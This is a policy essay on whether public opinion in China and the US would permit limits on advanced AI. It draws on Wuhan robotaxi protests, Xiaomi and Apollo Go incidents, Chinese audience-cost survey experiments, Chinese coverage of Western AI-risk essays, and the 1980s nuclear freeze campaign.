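In late June 2024, a Wuhan taxi company published a letter complaining that technology "makes the lower class hungry". Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) reports that the company wanted tighter limits on where driverless cars could operate. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, notes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the letter contains more about the harm done by ride-hailing apps than about driverless cars. But people online argued over the passages about driverless cars.

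The argument became national in July, after an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan. The pedestrian was jaywalking and escaped serious injury, but the discussion soon moved from safety to jobs. The Star's *Robotaxis are picking up pace* (2024) reports that one of the top hashtags in social media searches was "Are driverless cars stealing taxi drivers' livelihoods?" Opinion was divided, and many people liked the cheap rides. Sun, Jing and colleagues analysed 22,835 social media comments about Apollo Go in *The effect of technological innovation on taxi-driver profession*, and found that 6,228 (27%) were about taxi drivers.

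Wuhan residents also complained that the cars drove slowly and blocked traffic. Sixth Tone's *In Wuhan, Robotaxis Put China's Self-Driving Ambitions to the Test* describes a surge of complaints on a government website, some of which asked the authorities to limit or ban the cars at rush hour. Baidu called some of the complaints "malicious".

Most of the feared job losses had not happened. Wuhan had an estimated 24,000 taxi drivers and only 400 to 500 driverless cars. Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers* reports that four of 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of falling income. But drivers had reason to fear a larger fleet. Each driverless car completed up to 20 trips a day, compared with an average of 13.2 for ride-hailing drivers, and Baidu planned to have 1,000 cars in the city by the end of the year.

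The city's transport bureau at first played the problem down, telling reporters that the taxi industry was "relatively stable" and that Apollo Go had 400 cars in Wuhan, not the 1,000 claimed online. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), regulators froze approvals for several months in late 2024 to calm public sentiment, and resumed them in early 2025. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, adds that the freeze stopped Baidu from adding vehicles and expanding to more cities.

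### A fatal crash in 2025

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a roadside barrier in Anhui province, killing three college students. The car had a driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes but requires a person to stay ready to take over. *Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash* (Huang, 2025) reports that the system was driving at 116 km/h. The system detected an obstacle, alerted the driver and braked, and the driver took control. *Are consumers being lulled into a false sense of security* (City News Service, 2025) gives the speed at impact as 97 km/h.

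The families demanded a full investigation, and the state-run China Daily quoted one victim's father calling on Xiaomi for "a more detailed explanation". Other Chinese outlets questioned whether carmakers had made drivers overconfident by advertising these systems as smart driving. Some buyers may have lost confidence, since Fortune (2025) reports that Xiaomi's retail car sales fell from 29,200 in March to 27,200 in April.

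Driver assistance stayed on sale in China, but OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) reports that authorities tightened the rules on how companies promote and deploy it, and by July were finalising stricter safety requirements.

Another fatal crash that October, in Chengdu, is weaker evidence of unease about AI. Bloomberg's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Renews Scrutiny on Door Handle Design* (2025) reports that police suspected drunk driving, and public concern centred on electric door handles that bystanders could not open.

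### The Wuhan outage of 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of Wuhan's main roads, and several other vehicles ran into the back of them. Phoenix's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), an article marking 100 days since the breakdown, reports that some passengers spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them. One passenger said the system hung up whenever he pressed the emergency button, and that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

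The Phoenix article explains that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that their safety software then stopped them. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the findings of an investigation, but FintecDaily (2026) reported in September that Baidu's Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed.

The government's response extended beyond Baidu. Three national agencies met officials from cities with driverless cars and told local governments to review the cars' safety. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not expand their fleets, start test projects or enter new cities. After an industry-wide review ended in late June, regulators gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

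The industry kept growing during the freeze. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Baidu's rival Pony.ai had 1,700 driverless taxis by 24 May, 250 more than two months earlier, and that another rival, WeRide, had added about 200. Both companies may have been using permits they already held. On 25 May, with the freeze still in place, Shenzhen revised its local law to give driverless taxis more freedom. Baidu suffered most, because its Wuhan service was shut for four months and returned in August only in outlying districts.

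The change to the rules was more lasting. A draft national standard completed in June requires a car to handle a lost connection safely without relying on remote staff. In August the government unveiled the country's first binding rules of this kind, according to Zhang (2026) in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*. Expansion continued in October, when XPeng received approval to run trial driverless taxis throughout Guangzhou, according to Monika (2026) in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*.

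A smaller incident that month had no such effect. After a driverless car in Shenzhen trapped a passenger's hand, police examined the video and called it an accident. The operator, Pony.ai, blamed the passenger, according to Gasgoo's *Hand Caught in Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

### When officials respond

A field experiment by Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu, *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), tested what makes Chinese officials answer complaints. The researchers sent 2,103 county governments an online request for welfare payments in the name of a citizen in financial difficulty. Some counties, chosen at random, received only the request. Others received a version that also threatened collective action, threatened to complain to higher officials, or mentioned long and loyal Communist Party membership.

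About a third of the counties replied to the plain request. Both threats made a reply considerably more likely, while party membership made no clear difference. Officials who received the threat of collective action were also more likely to reply publicly. Scanlon cites field experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36% of queries, compared with 22% in the United States. But replying is much easier than changing policy, so these rates don't show that Chinese citizens get what they ask for more often than Americans do.

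The Wuhan drivers had leverage because they could gather in one place and because the online argument had brought their complaint to the attention of officials far above the city government. Sheehan heard that drivers had organised a "strike", repeatedly hailing driverless taxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working. He found no record of it and thinks it may have been a rumour. But several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told him that the outcry in Wuhan had made officials take the threat to jobs seriously.

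Sheehan's small surveys fit this account. In early 2024, about a dozen Chinese policy specialists ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth out of seven risks. In early 2026, they ranked it second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, and a weak job market would have increased the concern anyway.

Workers in other fields have gained some protection too. A 2025 ruling in Beijing held that a company could not dismiss an employee just because AI could do his job, and the city's labour bureau published it as a model for similar disputes. An industry representative told Scanlon that the food delivery company Meituan had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect human couriers. If this one person's account is right, officials sometimes act before there is a public dispute.

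The drivers met, at least partly, all four conditions under which opinion can bind a leader. They wanted a specific policy, limits on driverless taxis, and they cared about it greatly because it affected their income. Their interest did not depend on what American companies did, since a driver in Wuhan loses the same fares whether or not Waymo, Baidu's American rival, expands in San Francisco. They could not vote anyone out, but they could cause the kind of unrest that officials fear.

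The public's influence on the 2026 freeze is less certain. Officials had their own reasons to act when about 100 cars blocked a city's main roads, and might have done so even if nobody had complained. They also had to weigh public worry about jobs against the wish to compete with the United States.

Still, both freezes were small acts of restraint in a field where the two countries compete. China held back new permits for months without a promise from the United States to do the same. Baidu's shares fell by up to 3.9% in a day on news of the second freeze, but there is little sign that the wider public objected. Many people may not have known about it, because the news came from anonymous sources and the ministries did not comment. The delay was also short, and fewer new taxis for a few months are much easier to accept than a lasting disadvantage in advanced AI.

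### Censorship and reassurance

Censors evidently let through much of the anger over driverless cars. A question about drivers' livelihoods could hardly have stayed at the top of social media searches if censors had wanted to suppress the subject, and there seems to be no documented case of them deleting a specific complaint about the cars. The missing "strike" could be an exception. Sheehan thinks censors may have removed every mention of it, though he says such thorough removal would be unusual.

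Broader restrictions could still discourage complaints about AI. The free-speech group Index on Censorship describes an official campaign against several kinds of internet content, including posts that spread panic or exaggerate negative feelings. The campaign was not aimed at AI, but a video predicting that AI will leave millions without work could fall into both categories.

State media have tried to calm people while acknowledging some of their complaints. *Robotaxis* (Li, 2024), a China Daily article from September 2024, reported that Wuhan residents doubted the cars' safety, then gave Baidu's figure that Apollo Go had one-fourteenth as many insurance claims as human drivers. In March 2026, a People's Daily commentary argued that AI was not stealing people's jobs. Science and Technology Daily, another state newspaper, wrote that "technological anxiety must also be controllable" and told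 online platforms to stop warning people that they would fall behind without AI.

By June the tone was more sympathetic to workers. Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* describes a newspaper editorial that called for a "dam" to protect employees, closer oversight of algorithms and a greater say for trade unions. These articles, like the coverage of the Xiaomi crash, included criticism of companies, but it would be more dangerous to publish criticism of the government's decision to spread AI so quickly.

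### Why loss of control produces few complaints

A taxi driver can complain about driverless cars before he loses his job if he knows he is among those who would lose out. Loss of control of advanced AI, by contrast, would threaten almost everyone, so no particular trade, company or neighbourhood has more reason than others to organise against it. There is also no victim's father to quote and no obvious local official to petition.

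The Wuhan outage was an equipment failure, and the draft standard treats it as one, so it does not fill this gap. Passengers could not make the cars move, but a safety measure had stopped them, and police could still rescue the people inside.

Officials can still worry about loss of control without public pressure, and China's AI regulator has named it as a risk. Policy specialists in Sheehan's 2026 survey chose jobs and misinformation far more often than anything else on the list, which included catastrophic risk. If Chinese leaders did limit advanced AI to prevent loss of control, they would probably be following their own judgement or expert advice, since the public is not forcing them to act. The driverless-car disputes give no sign that the public would stop them.

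### Warnings about advanced AI in Chinese media

Chinese readers can quite easily find warnings about advanced AI, including warnings from the United States. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) draws on 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays, all of which predict that AI will be far more capable than people within a few years. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, collected the sources.

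| Essay | Main subject | Chinese sources | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Keeping the American lead through a huge government project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | How states could deter one another from building such AI | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027* | A race between the United States and China | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
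| *The Adolescence of Technology* | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the coverage came from technology and financial media, and from accounts on the messaging service WeChat. The state-run outlet The Paper also covered the last two essays. A million readers is a large audience for a long essay about AI risk, but it is less than 0.1% of China's population, and many of those readers probably already follow technology closely.

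The study found that 85% of the sources were neutral, taking no position on the essay's content. The author regards this as serious and sympathetic engagement. Some of it clearly was, such as a comment comparing humanity to passengers discussing dinner while their car goes over a cliff. But a neutral summary may also be a quick way to fill a technology page, and it doesn't show that the writer or readers believed the warning.

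The coverage was much less complete on politics. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for *The Adolescence of Technology*. The latter's author, Dario Amodei, heads the American company Anthropic and supports restricting chip exports to China. One financial news provider translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. Another translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities".

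The study attributes these omissions mainly to self-censorship by writers and editors, because the original essays remain accessible in China and some sources did discuss the country directly. Readers' tastes may also have contributed, since people interested in new technology may not care much about geopolitics.

The omissions probably make the warnings easier to accept, because readers don't learn that some of the people issuing them want the United States to stay ahead of China. They also remove much of what a reader would need to judge whether restraint makes sense. Someone who has read only the edited version knows why advanced AI might be dangerous, but may not have considered what China should do if the Americans keep building it.

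## Chinese survey experiments on backing down before a rival

A Chinese leader who limited advanced AI while American companies kept developing it might have to explain the decision to the public. The closest evidence on how the public would react comes from survey experiments about territorial disputes, in which Chinese respondents judged leaders who held back or backed down. The experiments test whether Chinese leaders face audience costs, which are public disapproval for retreating from a threat or commitment.

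### How a public threat can trap a leader

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models an international crisis as a war of attrition. At each moment, each leader chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which rises as the public confrontation goes on.

Suppose a leader would lose 10 units of whatever he values by going to war, and 2 units by backing down for every week of public confrontation. After five weeks, he would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, and from then on he would rather fight. If his audience cost rose by only 1 unit a week, he would reach that point after ten weeks. The side with the stronger domestic audience is therefore less likely to back down, and its threats are easier to believe.

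By this reasoning, a government that accepts a limit on AI without first threatening anyone faces no audience cost, because it isn't backing down. People may still dislike the limit itself. Survey researchers can separate objections to backing down from objections to the policy by comparing groups. If 60% of one group approve of a leader who stays out of a foreign dispute, and 45% of another approve of a leader who threatens to intervene and then stays out, the audience cost is 15 points. The 40% who did not approve even when the leader made no threat are a separate problem for the leader, and probably a more important one in the case of AI.

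Promises can have audience costs too. In a series of experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, empty commitments as well as empty threats drew substantial disapproval from people who worried about China's international reputation. In its 2017 national plan, China publicly set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government might therefore lose some approval if it accepted a limit that plainly put that goal out of reach, even without a prior threat.

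Some researchers doubt that audience costs matter much outside surveys, because they have found hardly any clear cases of them in crises since 1945. Leaders usually avoid threats that leave them no way out, and the public seems to care more about the policy than about the leader's consistency.

### Audience costs without elections

Fearon expected democracies to have stronger audience costs than other states. Military disputes from 1946 to 1999 support this only if all autocracies are grouped together. A country that believes a threat should be less likely to respond with force. After adjusting for differences such as military power and distance, the estimated chance of a forceful response was about 27% when the threat came from an established democracy, and about the same when it came from a single-party state. It was 48% when the threat came from a personalist regime, in which one person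 controls the security services and appointments to high office.

A likely reason is that senior colleagues in a single-party state can punish a leader who does not control the secret police, who could watch and arrest them. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, after making sure the secret police would cooperate. He had faced criticism at home for withdrawing Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, though that may not be why they removed him.

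China is a single-party state, but Xi Jinping has gathered a great deal of power, and it isn't clear whether the regime now works more like a personalist one. If it does, Xi has less to fear from colleagues who dislike a limit on AI, but the United States would also have less reason to believe that he would keep to it, because nobody at home could punish him for breaking his word.

Citizens can pressure an unelected leader by protesting. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that a government reveals something about its intentions when it permits or stops protests against a foreign country. Such protests are risky to suppress once they have begun and could turn against the government, so permitting them makes conceding more dangerous. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Beijing let large crowds demonstrate.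 In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, it prevented demonstrations. Weiss found that China's handling of protests affected American beliefs about its resolve.

Beijing therefore has some choice over how much pressure it faces, which American presidents rarely have. It also has a reason to exaggerate the pressure. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that Beijing often says popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, although it has extensive means of controlling opinion. The tactic has mixed results. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, a survey of experts in the region, signs of public anger in China made the experts think Beijing was more likely to use force and less likely to back down, but generally shifted the policies they favoured against Beijing's interests.

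American negotiators would have good reason to question a Chinese claim that the public would never accept a limit on AI, because the clearest public pressure over AI so far came from Wuhan taxi drivers who wanted less AI.

### Which justifications make a retreat acceptable

Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested what a Chinese leader could do or say to make concessions in a crisis more acceptable. Their 2015 survey experiment in China described a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. They compared support for a leader who simply made concessions, the baseline, with support for one who did so in each of five ways. The last column of the table is an extrapolation to AI and not part of the experiment.

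| How the leader backed down | Approval compared with the baseline | Possible equivalent for a limit on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promised economic sanctions instead of force | Higher | Accept the limit but restrict exports of minerals that American chipmakers need |
| Invoked China's peaceful identity | Higher | Present China as the responsible AI power |
| Cited the cost of conflict to China's development | Higher | Argue that a disaster caused by AI would set the economy back |
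| Accepted United Nations mediation | Higher | Adopt a limit that the United Nations proposed |
| Gave way to American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks | Accept the limit in return for relief from American chip controls |

Higher approval doesn't necessarily mean that most people approved. If 30% accepted a concession made without a justification and a good justification raised that to 40%, the justification would have helped, but most people still wouldn't have accepted the concession. The experiment is better evidence about how to present a retreat than about whether a leader can retreat without serious political damage.

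In a territorial crisis, a leader can argue that restraint protects economic development from war. That argument may not work for AI, because restraint could mean giving up the growth that most Chinese respondents told Ipsos they expect. The leader would have to persuade them that unrestricted AI is the greater danger to their prosperity, and that danger is much harder to picture than a war with Japan.

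The result on American threats is probably more relevant. Quek and Johnston conclude that an American attempt to force China to back down by making a crisis more damaging could make it even harder for China's leaders to do so. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China may provoke a weaker reaction than military threats, but they are still obvious pressure from the same rival, and a Chinese limit that followed them could easily look like surrender.

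American pressure could also reduce support for cooperation with other countries. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023), an article on the US-China trade war, argues that people treated badly by one partner become less cooperative with everyone. One country's trade barriers should then weaken the public's support for free trade in general. If chip controls work the same way, they could make Chinese people less willing to accept even a limit proposed by the United Nations.

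### Talking tough while holding back

A leader can also try to satisfy the public with words. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested this in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), with two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. One presented a hypothetical scenario, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Using real events is more realistic but gives researchers less control over what respondents already know.

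Respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, as the theory of audience costs predicts. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out. Approval of restraint also rose when the government said that holding back now would lead to success later. Reminders of past injustice by foreign powers had a similar effect.

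For AI, this suggests that a Chinese leader could condemn American chip controls in strong but general terms while quietly slowing some Chinese development. Declaring that China will never accept any limit would be a mistake if he might want one later. He could also say that China is going carefully to lead in the long run.

But people in Washington can read Chinese speeches. Americans who hear that a slowdown will help China win later may well conclude that China is using it to catch up, and an account of past injustice would hardly reassure them. So the most persuasive message at home could damage the agreement it is meant to protect. It is also unclear whether foreigners notice the domestic risks a leader takes. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) point out in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* that most experiments have studied the public of the country making a threat, and they examine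 how people in the rival country see audience costs.

Timing also matters. In other experiments, Chinese citizens reminded of foreign provocations disapproved more of government inaction, and American naval patrols in the South China Sea also increased the pressure on Beijing. New chip controls announced a week before a planned Chinese limit could make that limit much harder to defend.

### What the approval ratings measure

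The experiments on backing down measure approval of a leader or the government, which Chinese respondents tend to overstate. This matters less in an experiment than in an ordinary poll, because an experiment compares randomly chosen groups. If everyone overstates approval by 20 points, the difference between the groups stays the same.

The bias from exaggerated answers would not disappear if the exaggeration varied between groups. An official justification may show respondents which answer the government wants, so part of its apparent effect could be obedience. The drop in approval when a leader gave way to American threats is harder to explain this way, because caution would not lead anyone to criticise a Chinese leader. Some respondents were evidently willing to criticise one, at least when the leader was imaginary.

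A bigger obstacle to applying the results to AI is that the public would find a concession on AI less familiar and harder to see than one on territory. Chinese schoolchildren learn which islands belong to China, and everyone can see when a foreign flag goes up on one. People might not know that a cap on the computing power used to train AI exists if their chatbots still work as well as before.

On the other hand, few people in China would notice any change in their daily lives if Japan kept a disputed island, while many hope AI will improve their work and income. A limit on the most advanced systems need not take away products they already use, so they might not notice it at first, but they may resent it two years later if American products are much better by then. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 was a source of national pride, and a long run of Chinese failures could hurt that pride.

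### Three ways to present the same limit

Suppose China barred companies for one year from training any AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could describe this to the public as a concession to Washington, a Chinese initiative or a domestic safety rule. The likely reactions below are inferences from research on other subjects.

| Presentation | Closest evidence | Likely reaction |
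|---|---|---|
| Concession to Washington | Approval fell when a leader gave way to American military threats | Anger among nationalists, and suspicion that the Americans will cheat |
| Chinese initiative | Approval rose when a leader invoked China's peaceful identity or accepted United Nations mediation | Acceptance, perhaps with some pride if other countries join |
| Domestic safety rule | Chinese respondents preferred national to international AI rules, and freezes on driverless-taxi permits drew little public objection | Little reaction at first |

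Calling the limit a concession would be the worst choice for the government. But if the United States accepted a matching limit, both countries would be giving something up, and China could say that it had made the Americans stop too. People would still need a reason to believe that the Americans were complying, since Chinese respondents in *Beyond Killer Robots* had little trust in the United States to behave responsibly.

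Limiting AI first would fit what the Chinese government already says about itself, and most of the Peking and Tsinghua students thought that safe AI required cooperation with the United States. But if Washington ignored the move, Beijing would have to keep the limit alone or publicly drop it, which would make its commitment empty. It could avoid this by saying from the start that the limit will lapse unless the United States adopts one by a certain date.

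A domestic safety rule should do the Chinese government the least political damage. It needs no foreign partner, and the government can compare it to the rules for cars or medicines. But the United States would want proof that China was obeying the rule before accepting one itself, and inspections or shared data would show the Chinese public that another country was involved. An American president might also tell voters that he had forced China to stop. Many Chinese people would then first hear of the rule as a concession to Washington.

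The presentation that is safest for the government at home is therefore the least useful for an agreement. A government that makes a promise as a public initiative faces more criticism if it breaks it, so other countries have slightly more reason to trust that government.

### Whether China's leaders are free to accept limits

Chinese leaders arguably have plenty of room to back down, because most people in China are not demanding faster AI and the government has considerable influence over what they hear about it. In one experiment, state-controlled media's framing of domestic and foreign policy issues moved respondents towards the official position whatever their earlier views, and the effect lasted up to 48 hours.

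Newer research suggests that nationalist messages can also discourage criticism. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people in China short videos about a proposed Public Security Law and measured their willingness to send the government feedback. Nationalist videos supporting the law reduced critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, or 42%. This implies that about 11% of the comparison group were willing to criticise the law, compared with fewer than 7% of those who saw these videos.

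China's leaders have also backed down before. Tønnesson (2023), in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, studied three decades of disputes in the South China Sea and elsewhere, and concluded that China tends to retreat when it risks a major conflict, while keeping up its strong language. The Chinese public seems to accept a similar mix of restraint and bluster. Leaders may be less likely to retreat in AI, where they cannot see an approaching catastrophe as clearly as they can see an opposing fleet.

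Officials also use arguments to calm hostility towards foreigners. Quek and Chan (2025), in *Managing Nationalism*, used national survey experiments to test whether these arguments make citizens more willing to cooperate. They note that there had been little causal evidence on whether the government could restrain a nationalistic public, so confidence in its control of opinion has often rested on assumption.

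The counterargument is that the government has spent years promoting AI as part of China's national revival and would find it hard to change its message. Chinese opinion on security is already fairly hawkish. *How hawkish is the Chinese public?* (Kelley 2019) describes Weiss's research on five surveys from 1998 to 2016. Majorities wanted more defence spending and were willing to send troops to retake disputed islands. Younger people were more hawkish than older ones, and internet users were more hawkish than the public as a whole. Both groups probably follow AI more closely than others.

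These opinions may be less firm than they look. Weiss told Kelley that support for sending troops would fall by 20% if the question mentioned a fight. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion during international conflicts, including the 2012 dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands, also concludes that citizens weigh the downsides and that support for hawkish policies can shrink. The public may be slower to reconsider an AI race, because its downsides are harder to see than those of a war.

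As China ended its strict COVID policy in November and December 2022, official propaganda abruptly switched from defending the restrictions to defending reopening. *Twisted Tongue* (2025), based on a survey experiment that December, argues that gentle persuasion may fail during such a reversal because people have just heard the government make the opposite case. *Doublespeak* adds that blunt slogans could encourage people to act against local officials by making the central government's new policy look firm.

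The comparison with COVID is limited because reopening gave people back something they had lost, and many had protested for it. A slowdown in AI would require them to give up expected benefits for protection from a danger that few have experienced. It would also come at a bad time if they were dissatisfied with the economy, and *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex 2025) reports evidence that they are. The government could make the change less abrupt by first discussing the dangers of AI for a year or two, and Chinese officials have begun to discuss them.

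Media control also works only while it keeps opposing messages out. In the experiment by Fisman and colleagues, videos critical of the proposed law raised critical feedback by 6.6 points, to about 18%, a larger change than the nationalist videos produced. Censors could remove many posts that call a limit on AI a surrender, but people might find any that got through at least as persuasive as the official explanation.

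On balance, the evidence suggests that Chinese public opinion leaves leaders free to quietly adopt a domestic limit and probably free to propose a joint one. It also suggests that they would lose public support by visibly conceding to American pressure, though they might still be able to do so. The evidence for this freedom is stronger for a short limit than for one that leaves China clearly behind, because in the second case people would judge the result as well as the announcement.

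A Chinese leader may find it harder to persuade other members of the elite than the public. The surveys Weiss studied included 358 elite respondents, who were even more likely than ordinary citizens to want greater military strength. These respondents did not necessarily have a say in who leads China, and the surveys did not ask about AI. But if senior officials and officers share their outlook, a leader who accepted a limit would have to convince people who know exactly what China agreed to and can't be distracted by tough talk.

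## The nuclear freeze campaign and American restraint toward the Soviet Union

American voters usually know much less than their president about a rival's weapons and intentions, but they may still push him towards restraint. The closest precedent is the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement that each side could verify.

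The idea for the freeze campaign came from Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher. In 1979 the main American peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop building nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", as Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. From the start, she built the campaign on public support that was conditional on the Soviet Union stopping too.

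### From town meetings to Congress

In November 1980, voters in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts approved a freeze, on the same day that Ronald Reagan, who had promised to strengthen the military, won the presidency. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed one too. On 12 June, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, according to Wittner, in the largest political rally the country had seen. (*Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, puts the crowd at about 750,000.)

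That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together contained about a third of the electorate. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the localities. None of these votes could bind the federal government.

The campaign reached Congress in March 1982, when Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution for a "mutual and verifiable freeze", to be followed by reductions. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* reports that the House of Representatives rejected a similar resolution in August by 204 votes to 202, then passed a heavily amended one in May 1983 by 278 to 149. That October, the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside.

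The freeze thus gained 76 votes in the House in nine months. The Democrats gained about 26 seats in the November 1982 elections, which could explain about a third of the increase. The amendments probably explain much of the rest. One of them would have ended the freeze if reductions didn't follow within a set time, and both supporters and opponents claimed the final vote as a victory.

### How far support depended on the Soviets

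Public support for the freeze was high and steady. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as six polls in 1982.

But far fewer Americans supported a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union ahead. In a 1982 New York Times/CBS poll, 72% supported freezing both arsenals at their existing levels, while only 30% would support a freeze that gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982). At least 58% of the freeze's supporters (42 of the 72 percentage points) therefore supported it only if the Soviets didn't get ahead.

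Support for a freeze by the United States alone was even lower. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reports that 22% of the general public favoured one, based on interviews with 1,540 adults that May.

| What the question described | Poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A freeze by both countries, with verification | AP/NBC, April 1982 | 74% |
| A freeze by both countries at existing levels | New York Times/CBS, 1982 | 72% |
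| Joining a halt to nuclear tests that the Soviets had already begun | Gallup, April 1986 | 56% |
| A freeze that gave the Soviets an advantage | New York Times/CBS, 1982 | 30% |
| A freeze by the United States alone | Interviews in May 1983 | 22% |

None of these questions was directly about what people would want if the Soviets cheated. The closest evidence comes from the 1983 interviews, in which about three-quarters of the public did not believe the Soviets would allow inspectors to visit their nuclear sites. About three-quarters of non-evangelicals favoured the freeze. If the same share of the whole public favoured it, at least half of Americans wanted a freeze but did not believe the Soviets would accept the inspections it needed. Many of them may have been expressing a hope more than a demand.

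The Los Angeles Times' *Most Back Atom Test Ban* reports that in 1986, 56% of respondents wanted the United States to stop nuclear testing for as long as the Soviets did, and 35% did not. This split is a little surprising, because the Soviets had already stopped without waiting for the United States. The comparison with 1982 is rough, since a test ban is a different measure from a freeze. The 47% who thought war was more likely if the United States lost nuclear strength were more reluctant to stop testing than the 39% who saw the arms race as the greater risk.

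Reagan could argue that the Soviets were already ahead and that a freeze would keep them there, without having to persuade people that a freeze was a bad idea in principle. This shifted the debate from the 72% question to the 30% question. He endorsed a rival resolution for a "mutual, and verifiable freeze" that would begin only after both sides had reduced their forces to equal levels. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* added that the Soviets would have little reason to trade away superior weapons for inferior American ones. The Soviets had made much the same argument in 1964, when they rejected an American proposal for a partial freeze because it would have kept them in an inferior position.

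Most Americans don't seem to have accepted Reagan's argument. In late 1982, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* found that Americans most often saw the two countries as about equal in military strength. Strong majorities favoured a freeze "right now if the Soviets would agree" and preferred this to building more weapons first.

Reagan did make some progress, though. A poll for TIME after the November votes found that the share of Americans who thought the country had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself had fallen from 71% to 59% since October. Support for the freeze could stay at 72% even as more people doubted that it was a safe time to have one.

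### Whether the campaign changed policy

Reagan never agreed to a freeze. But in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the campaign influenced the treaty.

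Reagan's officials took the campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, who became his national security adviser, later described "a huge effort" to counter it, in which officials from several agencies travelled the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to instigate the campaign, a claim the FBI's report did not support. He also changed his tone, and in April 1982, soon after the resolution reached Congress, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

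The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes the most careful case for the campaign's influence. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) analysed American decisions during the Cold War statistically and found that protest was a significant reason the government sought talks on strategic weapons. Looking back on this research in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) says that Reagan's administration had wanted to delay talks until it had modernised its weapons, and that the freeze campaign made it start earlier. But he also found that protesters have little influence over the details once serious negotiations begin.

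The INF Treaty may be a partial exception. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have any medium-range missiles in Europe. According to the History News Network, Richard Burt, a State Department official, told a peace activist that evening that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. Reagan made the proposal partly to weaken the protests, but he was trying to influence European opinion, and the freeze had not yet reached Congress. If protesters deserve credit for the treaty's content, much of it belongs to the Europeans.

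Others credit the military build-up. The United States began deploying new medium-range missiles in Europe in late 1983, which gave it something to trade for the Soviet ones. A freeze in 1982 would have stopped that deployment and left the Soviet missiles where they were. This is a strong argument about the treaty, but it doesn't explain why the administration began negotiating before the build-up was complete.

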